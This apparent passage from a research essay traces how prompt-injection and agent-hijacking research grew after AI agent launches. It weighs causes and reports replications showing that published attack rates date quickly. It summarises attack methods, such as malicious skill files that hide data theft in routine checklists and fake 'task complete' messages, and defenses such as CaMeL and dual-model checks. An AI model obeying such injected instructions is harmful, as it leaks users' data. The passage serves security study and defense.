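|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 92% | 74% |
| System and tool hijacking | 5% | 16% |
| Stealing information or disrupting the service | 3% | 10% |

The classification seems accurate enough to detect shifts of this size. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 classifications, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the same target 94.5% of the time. The extraction step missed about one attack in ten, mostly obscure ones.

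Hijacking's share of the research therefore tripled while the whole field was growing, as one would expect if agents had attracted researchers' attention. It is less clear that the launches after October 2024 caused the increase, because the comparison starts in late 2023, when ChatGPT plugins were no longer new, and some of the shift had probably happened before Claude could use a computer.

The share of mentions in which a paper presented an attack as its own invention fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% by early 2026. Researchers seem to have been running out of ideas for new attacks and then found more at about the time the agents came out. But these figures cover attacks of all kinds, and attacks on chatbots still dominate. Of the 863 papers, 712 mention a way of getting past a model's safety training and 192 mention a prompt injection.

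Smaller counts are inconclusive. Chu describes exponential growth since 2023 in the survey's 116 papers on agent security, with 31 from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. Those two figures add up to 53, but elsewhere in the survey Chu gives the total for the same 16 months as 44. Chu also required preprints from 2024 or earlier to have at least 20 citations but exempted newer ones. Only 18 of the 44 recent papers would have met that requirement, so the growth depends heavily on the exemption.

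*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers papers collected up to 20 October 2025, the day before OpenAI launched Atlas. It includes 78 papers on prompt injection, 37 of them about attacks. Seventeen of the attack papers studied injections typed by the user, and 20 studied other routes, mainly text planted in outside content. The targets moved over time from bare models to applications and then agents, the same direction that Iyer and colleagues found. The survey lists a browser as the victim in only one of the 37 attack papers, so the shift was mostly towards other kinds of agent.

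### Other causes

Progress in the models is the most serious alternative to the launches as an explanation for the growth in research, because better models could have produced both the products and the research. Attacking an agent that performs poorly teaches researchers very little. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) ran GPT-4o on multi-step web tasks, and the model kept clicking the same spot without typing anything. One attack that told it to stop counted as a success, although the model would have failed the task anyway. Companies and attackers could do little with screen-based agents until models could use a screen.

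MCP, a standard, and OpenClaw, a program, help separate the effect of new products from that of better models, because both ran on models that people could already use. Researchers ignored each for months and then published many attacks within weeks. The growth in users fits those dates better than any large improvement in the models does. For Claude's computer use, the two effects can't be separated because the skill and the improved model came out together.

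The field's general growth explains much of the rise in the totals. Iyer and colleagues found growth in attacks on all four targets, including kinds of attack that need no agent. But the field's general growth doesn't explain why hijacking grew faster than the rest.

Researchers could also test agents before agent products were available. WebArena, a set of simulated websites, dates from 2023, and VisualWebArena and OSWorld followed in 2024. Anyone with a model and one of these environments could study attacks on agents without waiting for a launch. Two projects did not need Claude's new ability to get started. The paper on pop-ups, which came out within weeks of Anthropic's beta, relied on environments like these. *Imprompter*, which Willison was writing about on the day of the launch, describes disguised text that makes agents misuse their tools and demonstrates the attack on Mistral's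 chatbot.

The environments account for the academic work much better than for the first attacks. The attacks in the table of launches all came from people who tried the product and published what happened, not from benchmarks. Later benchmarks such as *RedTeamCUA* combined the two approaches.

The remaining explanation is money. Companies with something to sell published three of the six first attacks. HiddenLayer ended its report on Claude by presenting its own detection product, and Prompt Security did the same after retelling the same attacks. Brave was building a competing agent, a conflict of interest that Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) also pointed out in its coverage of Atlas. Being the first to break a famous new product is good publicity, which probably explains why security companies were so quick. HiddenLayer later found a flaw in ChatGPT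 Sites that exposed identifiers derived from users' email addresses in public logs, and OpenAI fixed it in October 2026.

HiddenLayer had as much to sell in December 2024 as in April 2025, yet it did not target MCP in between. Commercial interest can explain how quickly an attack follows once a target is worth attacking, and perhaps the alarming tone of the report, but not why the target became worth attacking. It also doesn't make the demonstrations wrong, since Rehberger and university researchers got similar results without a product to promote.

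### How quickly findings date

In June 2026 Saban, of the evaluation company Patronus AI, checked how well six prominent results on computer-use agents had held up. The published attack success rates were as high as 98%. Most of the exact attack texts had never been released, so he wrote his own versions from the descriptions in the papers. He tried these and other attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

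The tests used eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, with tasks of 4 to 12 actions. In the raw count, 2 of 158 attacks succeeded. Both successes were on a bank-balance task, which Saban excluded because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. None of the remaining 140 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate for this mix of attacks is probably below 2.6%.

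Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, even when the developer's standing instructions told it to follow any notices on the page, so its resistance must come from its training. The test could detect successful attacks, since 6% to 7% of attacks on simpler tasks succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Most of the successful attacks were messages saying that the task was already complete.

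Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In its browser test, the attack success rate dropped from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6, so a published rate can evidently go out of date in one release.

Other studies still found agents unsafe. In the SOPGuard study of the same month, Comet, also using Sonnet 4.6, leaked private data in most runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was also vulnerable to many of the hardest attacks in *RedTeamCUA*, for which Saban had no equivalent test. In both studies the harmful step looked much like part of the task, such as filling in a reply or following installation instructions. Many of Saban's attacks instead tried to divert the agent from its task, which newer models have learned to resist.

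Saban instead attributes the gap between his zeros and the published rates to how the attacks were written. The strongest earlier attacks came from programs that learn by trial and error which strings of text work, and the results can look nothing like ordinary language. His handwritten versions resemble the attacks that companies train their models to refuse. He tested this explanation with a simple automated attacker that had five tries at each combination of task and attack, and all 100 attempts failed. Five tries is very few, so the explanation remains unproved. Better support came in October from *BrowseSafe++*, where many rounds of automated rewriting turned weak injections into effective ones.

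The same two models did much worse outside the browser. Saban gave them coding tasks with a malicious skill file like those criminals had uploaded for OpenClaw. The best attack on Sonnet 4.6 hid the theft in a long checklist of routine steps and worked in all 40 attempts. The other two methods he tried on that model failed in all 80 attempts. Against GPT-5.4, the best of six methods worked 79 times out of 100. He suggests that companies have trained their models hardest where researchers have tested most, and web pages have had far more attention than skill files. If so, research has improved safety more in the browser than outside it.

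Many of the older results can no longer be repeated. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target in several papers, but Anthropic retired it before he could. He says that four of the six studies combine a retired model with unreleased attack texts, though in his table he marks only two, *RedTeamCUA* and a benchmark called WASP, as entirely impossible to reproduce.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and moved its users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The SOPGuard paper had reported an attack rate for Atlas two months earlier. Nobody can now install the browser it tested, but the problem it measured applies to any agent that carries text between sites.

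### From research to products

The influence of security research on agents is easiest to see when a company repairs a specific flaw. Perplexity's fixes to Comet after Brave's report and OpenClaw's change after Imperva's attack each closed one route of attack. Companies less often change an agent's design and name the research behind the change.

Chrome is the best documented case. Parker credits CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern as the two sources for the User Alignment Critic, the model that can veto the agent's actions. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind in 2025, and two of its authors, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, had earlier worked on AgentDojo. Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in April 2023. It uses one model, which can't act, to read untrusted text and a separate model, which never sees that text, to take actions.

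Google followed the idea only in part, and the model that plans Chrome's actions still reads hostile pages. Even so, a suggestion on a personal blog reached one of the world's most widely used programs in less than three years. Google also generates automated attacks on Chrome by having a language model vary examples written by security researchers.

Brave followed much of its own advice. Its agent, available for early testing in all versions of the browser by May 2026, runs in a separate profile without the user's logins, and users have to start it deliberately. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's request and never receives the raw page. This check is similar to Google's Critic, though the similarity doesn't show that either company copied the other. Brave decided against asking permission for every site because it had learned from its work on browsers that people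 come to ignore repeated warnings.

That is a reason for caution about Brave's largest claim. On his personal website, Brave's head of privacy and security, Shivan Kaul Sahib, writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" when it released Atlas. He doesn't say which ones and quotes nothing from OpenAI. Brave had published four recommendations on 20 August 2025, two months before the launch, so they can be compared with what OpenAI announced:

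| Brave's recommendation | Closest feature OpenAI announced for Atlas | Did OpenAI have it before August 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from the page | Training to ignore malicious instructions | In part |
| Check every action against the user's request | No clear match | – |
| Ask before sensitive actions | Pauses on sensitive sites | Yes, in Operator |
| Keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing | Agent mode and logged-out mode | In part |

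The last row is the best evidence for the claim. In Atlas, the agent can't act in the browser until the user turns on agent mode. Zenity Labs considers this a deliberate security decision and contrasts it with Comet, where the model determines when to start acting. Brave had recommended this restriction after its attack on Comet, and logged-out mode fits the same recommendation.

But OpenAI had its own reasons to build both logged-out mode and the pauses on sensitive sites. Operator and ChatGPT agent had run in a remote browser, apart from the user's ordinary browsing, and Willison noted that the existing agent already offered something close to logged-out mode. Moving the agent into people's own browsers removed that separation, so OpenAI would have needed some replacement even if Brave had written nothing. The pauses on sensitive sites go back to Operator's Watch Mode in January. They may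 not have worked very well at first. When Willison tried GitHub and a bank the day after the launch, Atlas kept going while he used another program.

Sahib may know more than he has published, for example from private conversations with OpenAI. The timing allows for some influence on how Atlas separates the agent from the user, but no public evidence confirms it. Resemblance alone would equally support other claims of influence, such as one for Rehberger. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) also says that the agent can't download files or run code in the browser, restrictions that would have stopped the "Support Tool" trick Rehberger used on Claude a year earlier. The post mentions neither Rehberger nor Brave.
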